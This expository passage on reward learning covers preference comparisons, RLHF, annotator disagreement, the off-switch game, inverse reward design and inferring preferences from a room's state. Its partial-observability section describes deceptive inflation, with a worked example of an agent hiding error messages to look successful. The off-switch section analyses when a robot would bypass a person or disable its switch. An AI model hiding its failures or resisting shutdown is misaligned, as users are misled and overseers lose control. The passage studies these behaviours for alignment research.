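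The formula implies that a person almost never picks the wrong clip when the other is far better. But people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, which turns a predicted probability P into 0.9P + 0.05. A single slip then adds at most about 3 to the training loss, so training is less likely to distort the rewards to fit it.

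Three processes run at the same time. In the first, a policy acts in the environment and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize the predicted reward. The second cuts clips out of the resulting trajectories and sends pairs of them to the person. The third refits the reward network to all the answers so far. The method keeps three copies of the network, each trained on a different random sample of the answers, and sends the person the pairs on which the copies disagree most. The average of the copies' rescaled predictions serves as the reward.

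Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, so a few thousand took a few hours. The tasks were controlling simulated robots and playing Atari video games, and the program had no access to the true reward.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Clear progress on most, and as good as or better than the true reward on some |
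| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | about 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the time, but changes of background confused it |

Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm supplied most of the comparisons in the first two rows. One of the researchers supplied the comparisons for two of the robot tasks, and researchers supplied all the comparisons in the last three rows. Each result based on human answers in the first two rows comes from a single training run. When trained on human answers, the program never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

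The program must also keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the network learned only part of the true reward, and the policy maximized that part without doing the task well. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

These tests measured how well the policy scored on the true reward, not whether the network had found that reward. In some cases the network had probably found a different one. Enduro gives points for passing other cars, but people tended to prefer any clip in which the car was getting closer to passing one. The program trained on these preferences beat one trained on the true reward with the same type of algorithm, because it was rewarded earlier.

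### Language models

This method suits language models because most people can say which of two replies they prefer but could not write a numerical reward for good answers. A person reads two replies to the same prompt and picks one, a reward network learns from these choices to score whole replies, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score well. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because a model that drifts may produce replies that the network scores too highly.

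Ziegler and colleagues applied comparisons to language models in 2019, Stiennon and colleagues used them to improve summaries in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues used them to train models to follow instructions in 2022. The approach became known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. A later variant, *direct preference optimisation*, does without a separate reward network and uses the change in a reply's probability since the start of training as its implied reward. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that direct preference optimisation still depends on the same link between choices and differences in reward. It also describes comparisons as the basis of much current reward learning for language models and agents that carry out tasks.

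Outside language models, researchers have also used comparisons to correct existing rewards. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's reward and learn a correction to add to it. They compare trajectories from the policy that the current reward produces with trajectories from a reference policy. When the preferences contradict the written reward, their method favours lowering the reward of the rejected trajectory over raising that of the preferred one, because they think most written rewards err by being too generous. The method matched or beat the alternatives on a set of tasks where policies exploit flawed rewards, and it needed fewer comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model generated the preferences in these tests, so the results do not show how well the method works with people whose choices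 don't fit that model.

### Summed reward or regret

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people judge a clip by the rewards it contains. Their Enduro experiment already cast some doubt on this, because people judging Enduro clips gave credit for progress that had not yet earned any points.

In the room from the first section, without the rug, each step subtracts 1 and reaching the goal adds 10. In one clip a person takes two steps towards the goal, and in another they take two steps away from it. The person doesn't reach the goal in either clip, so both clips total −2. Under the summed-reward model, people should choose each clip half the time, however large β is, but most people would presumably prefer the one in which the person walks towards the goal. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) presents a similar pair, also with totals of −2.

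In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox and other colleagues proposed that people instead judge a clip by its *regret*, the expected return that its actions gave up compared with acting optimally. In place of each step's reward, they use its optimal advantage:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

This is the advantage from COACH, except that the baseline is optimal behaviour instead of the learner's current behaviour. A step towards the goal is optimal, so its A\* is 0. A step away wastes two steps, one to leave and one to come back, so its A\* is −2. The two clips total 0 and −4, so at β = 1 the regret model predicts that people will choose the clip towards the goal 98 per cent of the time.

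When Knox and colleagues compared the two models on real people's preferences, the regret model described those preferences better and led to reward functions closer to what people wanted. They also found that the change in a person's prospects between the start and end of a clip carries information about preferences that the summed reward does not. They left tests of the regret model with deep neural networks to future work, so this evidence comes from simpler settings than Christiano's games and robots.

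The regret model also makes a strong assumption, that people know what optimal behaviour would have been. A rater who cannot tell good chess moves from bad ones cannot judge a clip of a chess game by its regret. The model also takes a lot of computation, because a program has to work out the optimal values again each time it updates its reward estimate. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes a method that avoids this by learning the policy directly from comparisons, but notes that the summed-reward model remains attractive because it is simpler.

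It may matter less than it seems if people judge by regret and the program assumes summed reward. The network then learns A\* in place of the reward. Where outcomes are certain,

A\*(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s)

This is potential shaping from the previous section, with V\* as the potential, so the optimal policy is the same. But comparisons between clips of equal length cannot show whether the network has added the same constant to the reward for every step. If it has added 1.5, a step towards the goal earns 1.5 and a step back earns −0.5, so the program can collect reward by pacing back and forth, as in the bicycle example. Christiano and colleagues happened to avoid this problem in their tests because they removed all endings that depended on the program's behaviour. They did this to stop the endings from giving hints about the task, but it also meant that every policy ran for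 the same time, in which case a constant per step does not change which policy is best.

The two models also give identical predictions if both clips begin in the same state, run until the task ends and involve no chance, because the optimal value of the starting state cancels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked for preferences over whole trajectories partly for this kind of reason, to reduce errors in the human model. The same argument applies when a person compares two complete replies to one prompt, if each reply counts as a single action. Each reply's regret is the reward of the best possible reply minus its own reward, and the best possible reply is the same for both. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports that the main method for training language models follows from either preference model. The disagreement between the two matters most for short clips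 that start in different places, as in the robot and Atari experiments.

### Annotators who want different things

A company that trains a language model usually pools the answers of many annotators and fits one reward network to them. If the annotators want different things, no single reward function describes them all, but the loss still has a minimum. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that the network then learns to rank the options by their *Borda count*, a quantity from an eighteenth-century voting rule. Here it amounts to the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others.

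The reason lies in the Bradley-Terry loss. Let u(A) be the fitted score of option A, and suppose that annotators compare every pair equally often. At the minimum, no small change in u(A) can reduce the loss, which requires

Σ P(A preferred to B under the fitted scores) = Σ (actual share of annotators who prefer A to B)

where both sums run over all the other options B. The model thus has to get each option's total number of wins right, but it may get individual pairs wrong. Since a higher score always means more predicted wins, the option with the most actual wins gets the highest score.

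For example, a chatbot can respond to a medical question with a direct answer, an answer with a warning, or a refusal. Sixty per cent of the annotators rank the responses in that order. The other 40 per cent are more cautious and rank the answer with a warning first, the refusal second and the direct answer last. The table gives each response's share of wins and its fitted Bradley-Terry score, with the direct answer set at zero.

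| Response | Against direct answer | Against answer with warning | Against refusal | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Answer with warning | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The answer with a warning gets the highest score, although 60 per cent of annotators prefer the direct answer to it. The fitted model predicts that only 42 per cent do. If the company had left refusals out of the comparisons, the direct answer would have scored highest. Including a response that the chatbot will never give can therefore change which of the other two it learns to give.

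The Borda count has no general tendency to favour good compromises, although the answer with a warning may be one, since nobody ranks it last. The count is based on wins and depends little on how strongly each annotator feels. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer X to Y by 1 unit of reward and 40 per cent prefer Y to X by 10. On average, Y is better by 3.4 units. Perfectly reliable annotators would choose X 60 per cent of the time, so X would get the higher score. If the annotators are noisy, with β = 1, those with the weak preference choose X only 73 per cent of the time, while those with the strong preference almost always choose Y. The overall share for X then falls to 44 per cent, and Y gets the higher score. Some noise can thus help, because it lets strength of preference affect the answers, and in this example more careful annotators would make the result worse.

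As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each option, so that a wide range can indicate disagreement. They report that this made chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to give harmful answers. But the method can't always detect disagreement. If 60 per cent of the answers favour X over Y, the annotators may belong to two camps, or they may all slightly prefer X and sometimes choose Y by mistake. With one anonymous answer per annotator, both explanations fit the answers for that pair equally well. Recording which annotator gave which answer, and asking the same people again, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

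The same distortion can arise when everyone agrees. Suppose all annotators rank the direct answer first, the answer with a warning second and the refusal last. If they find it hard to judge the direct answer against either of the others, they might get those comparisons right only 60 per cent of the time, while always getting the easy comparison between the warning and the refusal right. This would produce exactly the proportions in the table, and the answer with a warning would again come first. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* identifies this kind of failure in evaluators with limited time and attention. The fitted ranking can be wrong even when the majority is right about every pair, and collecting more comparisons of the same sort would only confirm the wrong ranking.

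### Annotators who see only part of what happened

All the calculations so far assume that people know what happened in the attempts they compare. This is less plausible when an agent runs hundreds of commands and then reports that it has finished. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people who see only part of a trajectory, form beliefs about the rest and choose according to the return they expect given those beliefs.

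Suppose an agent tries to install a program. Success is worth 10 to the user, failure is worth 0, and each happens half the time. An error message appears when the installation fails, so the user has learned to treat no message as a sign of success. The agent could also suppress all error messages, which would reduce the average value to the user by 1 because failures would take longer to discover.

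| Policy | True expected return | Return the user believes in | Evaluation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show error messages | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Suppress error messages | 4 | 10 | 6 |

A user who doesn't know about the suppression will prefer the second policy, and a network trained on this user's comparisons will reward it. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates the general result. Let J(π) be the true expected return of a policy, J_obs(π) the return that it appears to have, and Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π) the evaluation error. If π_obs is the policy that looks best and π\* is the one that is best, then J_obs(π_obs) is at least J_obs(π\*), and rearranging gives

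Δ(π_obs) − Δ(π\*) ≥ J(π\*) − J(π_obs)

An inferior policy can look best only if the error in its favour is at least as large as the return it gives up. In the example, the error is 6 and the lost return is 1. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training selects whatever looks best to the evaluator, and a policy can look better by hiding its failures.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. They also describe *overjustification*, where a policy gives up some real value to make its good work visible. For example, an agent might print a long log to show that each step succeeded when the user would have preferred a short message. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, standard training on comparisons always produces at least one of the two.

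One response is to include the user's limited view in the human model. If the observer knows what the user can see and what they will conclude from it, a preference for the silent installation no longer counts as evidence that the user likes suppressed errors. Lang and colleagues show that this is sometimes enough to recover the return function up to a constant, but in other cases ambiguity remains even with unlimited comparisons. The approach depends on knowing the user's beliefs, which someone would have to measure or guess.

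Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study the reverse situation, where the learner can't observe the full state. A chatbot, for instance, receives a user's words but can't observe their goals or mood. The learner builds a model of how the hidden state changes and what observations it produces, uses the model to estimate the probability of each hidden state at every step, and fits a Bradley-Terry reward to those estimates. Zolnouri and Cayci prove a three-part upper bound on the error in the fitted reward. The first part comes from the limited number of comparisons and shrinks as more arrive. The second comes from errors in the learner's model of the hidden state, and more comparisons do not remove it. The third comes from a restriction that keeps the calculation stable when the comparisons contain too little variety.

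Errors in the estimated hidden state could also build up from step to step. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that they stay bounded if

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

Here κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states under the same action, and κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the observation probabilities in any two states. Both run from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for identical probabilities. If κ_Φ is 0.5, κ_P has to be above 0.6, so the next hidden state can depend only weakly on the current one. The room in the first section doesn't meet the condition, because a step to the left from two different squares always leads to two different squares. That makes κ_P 0, and the left-hand side can never fall below 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work there without the guarantee. Zolnouri and Cayci tested it only on synthetic data.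 Their result also doesn't help with the suppressed error messages, because there the user is the one missing information, and even a learner with a perfect view of the installation would receive misleading comparisons.

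## Corrections, shutdowns, written rewards and the state of a room, 2015 to 2019

People who give demonstrations or compare clips usually do so to teach a program. From about 2015, researchers also began to infer rewards from things people do for other reasons, such as pushing a robot arm away to protect a laptop, switching off a machine to stop it, or walking around a vase on the way to a door. A designer writes a reward function as an instruction, but an observer can also treat it as evidence of what the designer wants. People provide such evidence with little extra effort, but interpreting it takes more guesswork, because the observer needs a model of why they acted as they did.

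### Pushing a robot arm

The work on corrections began with people who were still teaching deliberately. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, had a robot propose a trajectory and asked a person for a slightly better one. The person could choose from a ranked list on a touch screen, drag one point of the path on a display, or hold the robot's wrist and move the arm. The robot scored each path by a weighted sum of features φ, such as how far an object with one property (heavy, say) stays from an object with another (fragile). After each correction it changed the weights w:

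w ← w + φ(improved path) − φ(proposed path)

The corrections only need to close, on average, some fixed fraction of the gap in score between the robot's proposal and the best path, so the person doesn't have to know the best path. If the best path scores 10, the proposal scores 4 and the fraction is a tenth, the improved path only has to average 4.6. Jain and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the robot's average shortfall after T corrections has an upper bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so four times as many corrections halve the bound. Consistently biased corrections add a term to the bound that more corrections do not remove.

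They tested the method on 35 household tasks and 16 grocery checkout tasks, using experts' ratings of 3,400 trajectories to judge how well each program ranked them. The method ranked trajectories better than a planner with hand-written preferences. It also beat a program that accumulated contradictory examples because it treated every correction as the best possible path, which people can't be expected to provide.

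A push during a task is less deliberate. The standard response was *impedance control*, in which the robot acts like a spring attached to its planned path. A person can push the arm aside, but it returns to the path as soon as they let go. If a robot is carrying a mug too high above a table, the person has to keep pressing down until the task is over. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that a push usually means the robot has the wrong reward function. Their robot responds by changing its reward function and replanning the rest of the task.

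A push happens at one moment, and the robot has to guess what whole path the person had in mind. It does so by bending the planned path smoothly:

intended path = planned path + μA⁻¹U

U contains the force of the push at the current moment and zeros at all other moments. The matrix A measures how much acceleration a change to the path would require, its inverse spreads the push over neighbouring moments, and μ sets the size of the change.

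For example, suppose a plan has three points, each 40 cm above the table, between a fixed start and a fixed end, and A sums the squared accelerations at those points. A push at the middle point then moves it 1.5 times as far as its neighbours. If the neighbours drop by 10 cm, the middle point drops by 15 cm, so the intended heights are 30, 25 and 30 cm.

The robot then compares the feature totals Φ of the two paths:

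w ← w + α(Φ(intended path) − Φ(planned path))

The total height falls from 120 to 85 cm, so with a step size α of 0.01 the weight on height falls by 0.35. Jain and colleagues use the same rule apart from the step size, but here the robot has constructed the better path itself.

Bajcsy and colleagues derive the rule from a version of the Boltzmann model. The probability of an intended path rises exponentially with its reward and falls with its squared distance from the planned path, because moving the arm further takes more effort. Calculating the denominator exactly would require summing over every possible path, so they approximate it around the current plan. They also assume a bell-shaped prior centred on the robot's initial weights. The most probable weights are then the initial ones plus α times the sum of the feature differences so far.

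Ten people with technical backgrounds tested the method on a robot arm with seven joints. The robot carried a cup and began each task by making a mistake, either tilting the cup, lifting it too high or carrying it over a laptop. Each person attempted each task twice with the learning robot and twice with impedance control. With the learning robot, people used less force, spent less time pushing and got better trajectories, and all three differences were highly significant. The table shows average survey scores on a seven-point scale.

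| Survey item | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| The robot worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| The robot's response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The researchers chose the goals and showed them to the participants, because they could not observe anyone's private preferences. They also gave the robot the right features, only two per task. The study therefore shows that people can convey an assigned preference by pushing a robot that has already been given the two features that might matter.

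With more features, the robot can learn things from a push that the person didn't intend. Someone who presses down on the arm to lower a mug may also tilt it, and the robot would then learn to tilt mugs. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, reduce this problem by updating only the feature most closely correlated with the correction. A person who wants to correct two things will then need more than one push. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) infers the weights from a series of pushes. In its example, robot arms carry a bag past some cabinets and must not squash it. A push that moves one arm clear of the cabinets could squash the bag, and only the next push would show that the person wants to avoid this.

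All these methods assume that a push is intentional. If someone stumbles against the arm and knocks it towards the table, the robot will infer that the person wants the mug carried lower.

### Switching a robot off

A person who switches a robot off gives much less detail than one who pushes it, and the robot may have a reason to prevent it. A robot that maximises a fixed reward will usually collect less of it when switched off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would do better to leave the switch alone. Their robot tries to maximise value for a person but is unsure how much its planned action is worth to that person. Call this value U. The robot has three options:

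- It can act at once and bypass the person, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the action is worth 4 and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −6. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1. If the robot waits, a perfectly rational person will allow the action when it is worth 4 and stop it when it is worth −6, so the expected value is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, which is 1.8 higher than acting at once.

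The general formula for the advantage of waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the expected value given the robot's beliefs and π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. With a perfectly rational person, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action might be good and might also be bad.

People also make mistakes, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model with the Boltzmann rule for two options, π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)). The table applies the rule to three robots with different degrees of confidence.

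| Robot's belief about U | Act at once | Wait, perfectly rational person | Wait, β = 1 | Wait, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of 4, 30% of −6 | 1.00 | 2.80 | 2.75 | 1.04 |
| 95% chance of 4, 5% of −6 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 3.73 | 2.17 |
| Certain of 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.93 | 2.39 |

The first robot should wait even for a very unreliable person, though waiting is then only slightly better than not waiting. The second should wait for a fairly reliable person but not for an unreliable one. The third gains nothing by waiting even for a person who never makes mistakes, and it does worse by waiting for anyone who does.

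If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula becomes

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(override)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the probability of permission rises as the action becomes more valuable. The first term is the benefit of the person's knowledge. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and is zero if the person's decisions have nothing to do with U. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if overrides, meaning decisions that go against its best guess, happened at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler alone to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be a bad idea.

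Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy estimate of what a customer wants. Its average value to the customer was highest when its uncertainty matched the real quality of that estimate. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

These results come from proofs and simulations, with no human participants. Later analyses keep the basic structure. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the robot's ignorance of U as a random draw at the start of the game that only the person sees. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates a preference, and the robot uses a statistical model to estimate the person's values. A robot facing a fully rational person still never disables the switch. With a person of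 limited rationality, uncertainty is necessary but not always sufficient for the robot to leave the switch alone, as the second row of the table shows for β = 0.1.

The argument also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. People also switch machines off for reasons that the game leaves out. Someone who turns off a vacuum cleaner to answer the phone wants quiet for a few minutes. A robot that updates its estimate of the reward after each halt, as the common formula of 2020 allows, could infer that the person does not want the carpet cleaned.

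### Rewards written for one environment

Even when a designer has written a reward function, the true reward still has to be inferred, because the designer wrote the function with particular environments in mind and probably checked it only there. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that scores well under the true reward in the *training environment*, the one the designer had in mind.

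Let J(v, w) be the expected return, under the true weights w, of a robot that follows the written weights v in the training environment. The probability that the designer writes v is then

P(v | w) = exp(β · J(v, w)) / Σ exp(β · J(v′, w))

where the sum runs over every set of weights v′ that the designer could have written. This is the Boltzmann rule again, with reward functions as the options and β as the designer's reliability.

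Suppose a designer wants a robot to cross the room with the rug and considers two rewards. One subtracts 2 for each step on the rug, so the robot takes the long route. The other ignores the rug, so the robot takes the short route. The designer writes the first. Choosing between these rewards amounts to choosing between the two routes. If β = 1 and the observer starts with even odds on a true penalty of 0 or 2, the probability they assign to a penalty of 2 therefore rises to 0.88, just as it did after they watched a person take the long route once. A written penalty of 50 would have the same effect as one of 2, because the robot would take the same route.

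The robot now moves to a second room with wet paint on the floor. The written reward gives paint a weight of zero. But the first room had no paint, so either written reward would have performed just as well there with a true paint penalty of 100 as with one of 0. The likelihood is therefore the same for every paint penalty, so the zero is not evidence that paint is harmless, and the observer's belief about paint stays at the prior.

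*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the set of possible true rewards can differ from the set of rewards the designer could write. The true reward can therefore include things, such as paint, that the designer could not express.

Computing the sum is difficult because each reward in it requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One uses a random sample of possible written rewards. The other replaces the sum over rewards with the sum over trajectories from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In effect, the robot works out how it would behave in the training environment, then infers the reward as if it had seen β expert demonstrations of that behaviour.

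The robot also needs a way to act when it is uncertain about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of candidate rewards and choose the path that does best under the worst of them. Under Ramachandran and Amir's rule, which follows the average of the candidates, the robot would walk straight through paint if the candidate weights on paint averaged zero. The worst case can only be defined relative to a reference point, because adding a constant to a reward changes its size but not which behaviour it favours. In a preliminary comparison, the best reference point was the robot's average behaviour in the training environment. Taking the worst case separately at each step also helped, because no single candidate then had to be the worst for every type of terrain.

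They tested this in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of each test map was lava, which the designer had not thought of. The measure was how often the robot touched lava. There were four versions:

- In the first, the robot had a separate feature for lava, but the designer had no reason to set its weight.
- In the second, two sensors agreed about every type of terrain in training. In the test, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
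- In the third, the robot received 50 numbers for each square and no label. The designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrain.
- The fourth was like the third, except that a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target.

The robot that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. In the second version, the inverse reward design robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised, because the designer could equally well have put the weight on either sensor. The fourth version was much harder for every method because the classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labelled it as the target, so the robot had to reason from incorrect labels.

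In the first two versions, the program picked the written reward at random, and in the other two it used fixed values of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The experiment shows that the inference leads to caution in the right places. Because no person wrote a reward for these tests, it doesn't show that real designers make the kind of errors the inference assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list systematic errors and studies with people as future work.

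Planning for the worst case also has drawbacks. The robot avoids everything unfamiliar, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. The method can also discard information the designer meant to give. If the designer anticipates wet paint and writes a penalty of 5 for it, although the training room has none, the robot treats the penalty as no more informative than a zero. The researchers suggest using the remaining uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

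A designer can also supply more evidence by writing several rewards. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment and doesn't have to find one that works in all of them. The method treats these rewards as independent pieces of evidence, so it can multiply their probabilities. A reward written for a room with paint would then settle what remained uncertain after the designer wrote one for the room with the rug. The independence assumption would fail if the designer copied a mistake from one reward to the next.

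### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that a robot can infer people's preferences from a room without having seen anyone act, because people have already arranged the room to suit themselves. If a fragile vase in the middle of the floor is still whole, whoever lives there has probably been walking around it. Such evidence is useful because people who write rewards tend to forget preferences that the world already satisfies. Someone who tells a robot to go to the door may not think to add that it should leave the vase alone.

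The observer doesn't know what the person did, so the calculation adds up every possible past that ends in the observed state s₀:

P(s₀ | R) = Σ P(past | R)

Each past is a trajectory that ends in s₀, and its probability comes from a Boltzmann-rational model of the person. An intact vase is evidence only to the extent that a careless person was likely to have broken it.

Suppose that a careless person, who does not mind breaking the vase, gets 2 less reward for going around it than for walking through it, while a careful person, who does mind, gets 2 more. With β = 1, the careless person goes around it with probability 0.12 on each crossing, and the careful one with probability 0.88. The table shows how the observer's belief that the person is careful, initially 0.50, depends on what the observer assumes about the past.

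| Assumed past | Vase intact if careless | Vase intact if careful | Belief that the person is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crossings | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| One crossing | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Two crossings | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| One crossing, with an even chance that it began where the vase was not in the way | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

The vase is intact in all four rows. The differences come entirely from the assumed length of the past, which Shah and colleagues call the horizon, and the assumed starting state.

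They tested the idea in small grid worlds. In most of them, the written reward was only for reaching a purple door. Their method added the inferred reward to the written one. They compared this method with following the written reward alone, with a penalty for any change to the features of the room, and with a penalty for making other states harder to reach.

| Test | Written reward alone | Penalty for changes | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the room |
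|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase near the person's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train that can break | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples, with no written reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train that needs batteries, complete reward | Succeeds | Depends on the size of the penalty | Depends on the size of the penalty | Succeeds |
| Train that needs batteries, incomplete reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
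| Vase far from the person's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the apple test, the robot saw two apples in a basket near some trees, inferred that the person wanted apples, and picked more. When it used either penalty instead, it picked none. The test had no written reward, so the robot's total under the penalty for changes could never be positive, and it did best by doing nothing. In the toy train test, the penalty for changes made the robot break the train at once to stop the train's location from changing.

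The battery test also illustrates partial identifiability. One of two batteries was gone and the train was running, so the person might have wanted a running train or might have wanted to get rid of batteries. These goals are hard to tell apart from the final state, and the inferred reward gave some weight to each. The robot still succeeded, because putting a battery in the train satisfies both.

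In the last test, the person's shortest route did not pass near the vase, so the intact vase was no evidence that the person cared about it, and the robot walked through it. The robot avoided the vase when it did not know the starting position and considered every one equally likely. Some of the possible routes then passed the vase, so the intact vase was evidence again. In the other tests, this uncertainty mostly weakened the inferred preferences without changing whether the robot succeeded.

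The effect of a wrong horizon depends on the preference being inferred. If the observer assumes the person has taken only one or two actions, almost any goal could explain them. If the assumed horizon is too long, the evidence about vases becomes stronger, because the vase has survived for longer. But the evidence about apples becomes weaker, because someone who has collected only two apples in 100 steps cannot care much about them. Shah and colleagues conclude that a horizon that is too long still tends to give the right answer about what a robot should *not* do.

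These tests used known dynamics, hand-written features and worlds small enough for the program to account for every past. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the full sum with samples. Their program learns to run the simulation backwards: one neural network guesses which action the person has just taken, and another guesses the state before it. The program then repeats three steps:

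1. It simulates backwards from the observed state and records the features along the way.
2. It simulates forwards from where that past began, with a person who follows the current reward estimate, and records the features again.
3. It adjusts the reward weights in proportion to the difference.

If the current estimate is that the person wants to break the vase, the forward simulations will contain a broken vase, while the backward simulations cannot because they have to end with an intact vase. The adjustment therefore raises the reward for intact vases.

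Lindner and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, using between 1 and 50 states from a policy trained on the true reward. Given a single state of Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, the program learned to run forwards with an average return of 4,591, compared with 13,236 for the policy that had produced the state. A simpler program, which ignored the past and rewarded states that looked like the observed one, did better, with 6,466. Its lead was larger for running backwards, at 12,443 to 5,730. A snapshot of a running robot includes its speed, so it already specifies the task quite well. Simulating the past helped more when the snapshot was less explicit. For balancing on the front leg, the program learned a fairly good imitation from one state, while the simpler program's behaviour did not resemble the original at all.

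The choice of horizon also matters less in this version. The networks learn from many kinds of trajectory, not only from ones of a fixed length with a known start, so the program can begin with a horizon of one step and lengthen it gradually. For the balancing skill, it simulated at most ten steps back, because errors in the backward simulation accumulate. Lindner and colleagues suspect that this is why the robot sometimes fell over.

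Both versions assume that the state of the world results from one person pursuing what they want. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but it is there in spite of what they do, so the method would not infer this preference. Lindner and colleagues add the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. An observer who assumes he had time to tidy up will conclude that he likes the mess. They also expect that places where many people act at once will need new algorithms. In a shared kitchen, dirty dishes may pile up because the residents disagree about whose turn it is to wash them, even though everyone would prefer an empty sink.

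## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from irrationality, 2016 to 2019

The Boltzmann rule allows only for random mistakes, but many human mistakes go the same way every time. A smoker who wants to quit may still smoke every day. An observer who treats each cigarette as a noisy choice of the better option will become more certain with each day of data that the smoker does not want to quit.

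### Modelling known biases

One remedy is to put specific biases into the human model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open, and who may discount the future *hyperbolically*. Hyperbolic discounting divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, for some constant k. Unlike a fixed discount rate γ, it can reverse a person's ranking of two options as the person gets closer to them.

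Suppose a person with k = 1 is going to lunch. A doughnut is worth 10 when they eat it and −7 one step later. A meal at a vegetarian café is worth 2 when they eat it and 8 one step later. The direct route to the café takes 5 steps and passes the doughnut shop after 3. A 7-step detour avoids the shop.

| Option | Value at the start | Value at the doughnut shop's door |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut | 1.10 | 6.50 |
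| Café by the direct route | 1.48 | 2.67 |
| Café by the detour | 1.14 | – |

The direct route to the café looks best at the start, but the doughnut looks best at the shop's door. A *naive* person doesn't foresee this change, so they set off for the café by the direct route and end up with a doughnut. A *sophisticated* person foresees that the direct route will end with a doughnut, which is worth 1.10 when judged from the start, and so takes the detour.

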